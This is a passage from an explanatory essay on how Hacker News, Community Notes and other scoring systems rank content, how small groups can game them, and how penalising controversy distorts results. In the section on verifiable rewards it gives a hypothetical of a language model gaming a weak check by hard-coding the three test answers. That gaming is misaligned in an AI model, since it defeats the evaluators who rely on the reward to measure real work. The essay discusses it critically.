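The rule doesn't distinguish quarrels from good conversations. The user who described it complained that it also sinks mildly interesting threads in which many people have something to add but few vote. A moderator who posts as dang confirmed that the site has a "flamewar detector" and said that staff review the affected threads and remove the penalty from those that aren't flamewars. This safeguard is sensible for a site with one front page but would be hard to extend to a network with hundreds of millions of posts a day.

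People could also easily trigger the penalty on purpose. Suppose a link has 100 votes and 80 comments. If seven people who dislike it wrote three comments each, the total would reach 101, and the rule as users describe it would sink the link. This example is calculated from the reported rule, not taken from a documented attack, and a moderator who noticed could reverse the penalty. But the seven people would not need to look hostile, since friendly comments count too.

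### Agreement across camps

A small group can bury a post because every vote counts the same. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, instead relies on agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging. Users write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters on both sides find it helpful.

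Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a study by researchers at Stanford and X, give the core of the model. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n* as

*r̂* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

- *μ* is the overall mean, which reflects how generous ratings are across the whole system.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's intercept. Someone who calls nearly everything helpful has a high one.
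- *i*ₙ is the note's intercept, the part of its appeal that the other terms can't explain. This is the score that decides whether X shows the note.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls the first three terms "General Mood," "Contributor Friendliness" and "Note Helpfulness." Nobody labels raters as left or right. A computer chooses all the values together so that the predictions fit the ratings, with a penalty on large values. The viewpoint axis emerges from which raters tend to agree with each other. X uses a single axis, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, so every rater falls into one of two camps or near the midpoint between them.

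A note counts as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40, and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or below. Otherwise it needs more ratings. Other conditions also apply, including that the note's own viewpoint factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, the raters in one camp all have a factor of 1 and those in the other a factor of −1, and their own intercepts are zero. The first camp has 900 raters and the second has 100. Ignoring the penalty on large values, two notes might come out like this:

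| Note | Average rating, large camp | Average rating, small camp | Average of all 1,000 | Note's intercept | Note's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Shared | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 |

The values for the one-sided note come from two equations, 0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.90 for the large camp's rating and 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0 for the small camp's. Adding them gives *i*ₙ = 0.15, so X would not show the note, even though its average rating is higher than that of the shared note, which passes with 0.45. The viewpoint term accounts for most of the large camp's high rating. Doubling the size of the large camp would raise the one-sided note's average but leave its intercept at 0.15. *Birdwatch* (2022), the original paper on the system, states that a high intercept requires helpful ratings from raters with diverse viewpoints.

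Real notes must also overcome a penalty on large intercepts. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that this penalty acts like about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness added to every note. If a note's *k* ratings exceed what the other terms predict by an average of *r̄*, its intercept is *r̄* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97). To reach the threshold, a note needs an *r̄* of at least 0.76 with ten ratings, but only 0.47 with fifty. The penalty protects against a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. About a third of the notes that failed only on the intercept would eventually have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. But 44 percent of the older notes in this group received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

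### How well Community Notes works

The notes that X does show seem to be accurate. Laprevotte cites one study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and another in which professional fact-checkers agreed with the notes far more often than they disagreed. Studies also found that notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent.

The main weakness of Community Notes is that most posts never get one. On X, no note ever appears on 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note. X publishes about 9 percent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post went up, and notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement had already happened. Meta, which adopted X's published algorithm in 2025, reported publishing only 6 percent of proposed notes and concluded that its system was too slow and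 too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of several notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule approved 35,945 notes that X had not published. It approved the notes that both systems published a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. A separate group of raters, sampled to represent the population, graded the additional notes about as highly as the notes that only X published. This is encouraging, but people can find a note helpful even when it is wrong.

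Bridging is harder to game than a vote because a camp gains little from having more raters, but it isn't immune. Selvam and colleagues estimated that in the core model, without X's other defenses, a small coordinated group could push up to 10.7 percent of lower-scoring notes over the threshold. X has since added protections. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could also keep targeted notes from appearing.

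The formula also has no term for truth. If both camps share a misconception, a note that repeats it will do as well as the shared note in the table. The false announcement of a water refund could pass easily, since customers on every side would welcome one. Agreement across camps is good evidence when the likely errors are partisan, because each side has a reason to look for mistakes that favor the other. It is much weaker evidence when everyone wants to believe the same thing.

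### Scoring accuracy directly

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google tried to avoid relying on popularity by scoring web sources on whether their facts were correct instead of on who linked to them. Software extracted statements from web pages, and a statistical model estimated which were true. The model had to distinguish errors on the page, such as a wrong date, from errors the software made when reading it. The team applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. People checked a sample of the results and confirmed that the method worked.

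Under a method like this, a library's warning link would not help a hate site. But the owner of a bad site could raise its score by adding harmless facts. A page with 99 correct dates and one false claim about vaccines would score 99 percent, even though the false claim could hurt somebody. A site can also mislead people with statements that are individually true. For example, a propaganda page about Martin Luther King could get every date right.

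Developers of language models now use a similar idea in training. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program scores each answer. In the examples in *What Broke & Why* (2026), it checks whether a math answer matches the known result, a code patch passes its tests, or a search agent's answer contains the correct fact. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs and games with a clear winner. Users' reactions and mistaken opinions can't change the score, so a model trained this way gains nothing by provoking or flattering people.

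The model can still exploit a weak check. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the reward comes from running it on three examples. A program that stores those three answers would get full marks and fail on every other list. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states the general problem that failing a check is evidence that an answer is wrong, but passing means only that the check found none of the faults it looks for. A formal proof checker comes closest to avoiding this, although someone still has to make sure that it checked the statement people care about.

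Most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way. A program can compare a stated lead level with the water company's test results, but it can't look up whether a worried parent should buy a filter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, concludes that verifiable rewards capture a narrow notion of quality and that subjective or context-dependent tasks still require human feedback. Developers can combine several rewards, as Meta did for its chat characters, but the rewards that depend on approval still have the same weaknesses.

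Another option is to use a language model as the checker. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that a model's yes-or-no verdict on an answer can be noisy when the answer meets some requirements but not others. It instead breaks the task into a checklist and has the model judge each item separately. This gives a more detailed score, but each judgment still comes from a model that may make the same mistakes as the model it is grading.

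Language models can badly misjudge scientific papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three freely available models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. Without web access, the models classified 82 to 88 percent as not retracted. In a follow-up, Thelwall gave the models the full texts of thousands of published articles from eight journals and asked whether each contained "clear errors" in its methods, with instructions to leave out anything uncertain. All three reported clear errors in most of the articles, and one did so in at least 97 percent of its answers for every journal.

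In 30 articles, Thelwall found that some of the reported errors were not real and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two seemed plausible, and they were too complex to be sure about. A reward based on such a judge would penalize nearly every paper, so it would do little to identify the ones that deserved a penalty. More capable models with web access might do much better, but someone would have to test them against errors that experts had already confirmed.

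### The case for protecting controversy

Controversy isn't evidence of error, which is a serious problem for all the repairs that lower a score because people object. People argue about claims that matter to them, and an important new result often contradicts what other experts have spent years defending. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. For much of that time, a citation index that subtracted objections would have ranked his work below work that nobody read.

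This could happen even if wrong papers were more likely to draw criticism than sound ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are wrong, and critics publish objections to 30 percent of the wrong papers and 10 percent of the sound ones. They would then have criticized 30 wrong papers and 90 sound ones, so a penalty on criticized papers would hit three sound papers for every wrong one. In practice the ratio could be worse, because prominent papers draw a disproportionate share of criticism, and people may examine them closely whether or not they are flawed.

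The penalty would also change how people behave. If a study found a company's product dangerous, the company could lower the study's standing by paying for critical letters. Scientists who wanted to protect their scores would choose uncontroversial topics. On a social feed, corrections might suffer first, since someone who tells a crowd that its favorite story is false will get plenty of objections. In the earlier example, the neighbors voted down the engineer who had the test results.

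Some evidence suggests that rewarding agreement has this effect. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring raters by whether their ratings matched a note's eventual status, and used the scores to decide who could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained moved closer to the center. Among 1,202 users active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Notes on controversial topics also became less common relative to notes on other topics.

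Part of this may be good news, since raters who stop voting along party lines may have become fairer. Other changes at Twitter that autumn, including the change of owner, may also have contributed. But established users shifted more than new ones, as one would expect if they were adapting to the new rule. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret the shift as strategic conformity. If they are right, the system now gets less independent information on the topics where that information matters most, and some of the agreement it finds between camps is conformity that the rule encouraged.

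Their alternative gives more influence to raters whose judgments are consistent after the model accounts for their viewpoint and the note itself. A rater could then regularly disagree with the majority without losing influence. In their tests, this predicted new ratings better than X's method, but it would still give more influence to raters who were consistently mistaken.

Hacker News has a partial answer to the objection. *How Hacker News stays interesting* (2019) quotes the site's reply to a question about why a post had vanished from the front page. The site explained that a moderator's penalty, the detector for overheated discussions and flags from users had all played a part, and that these were mainly about the kind of discussion such articles cause, "not about the article itself." A site may reasonably prefer calm conversation, but the article's writer still loses readers. A university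 could not use the same defense, because it uses citation counts to judge the work itself.

The objection applies most strongly to negative weights and penalties on dispute, and much less to giving objections no weight. If angry replies neither raise nor lower a post's score, its author gains nothing by provoking them and its opponents can't use them to push it down. A false post with many fans will still do well, and fixing that requires a check on accuracy.

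An objection can also be useful without changing a score, if people can see it. Community Notes places a correction under a misleading post, where readers can judge it. Few later authors cite critical letters, but journals could similarly display them on the page of the criticized paper. Some of the letters would be wrong, and a critic could attach weak ones to a good paper, so editors would still have to review them. But scientists would at least know that there were objections before relying on the paper.
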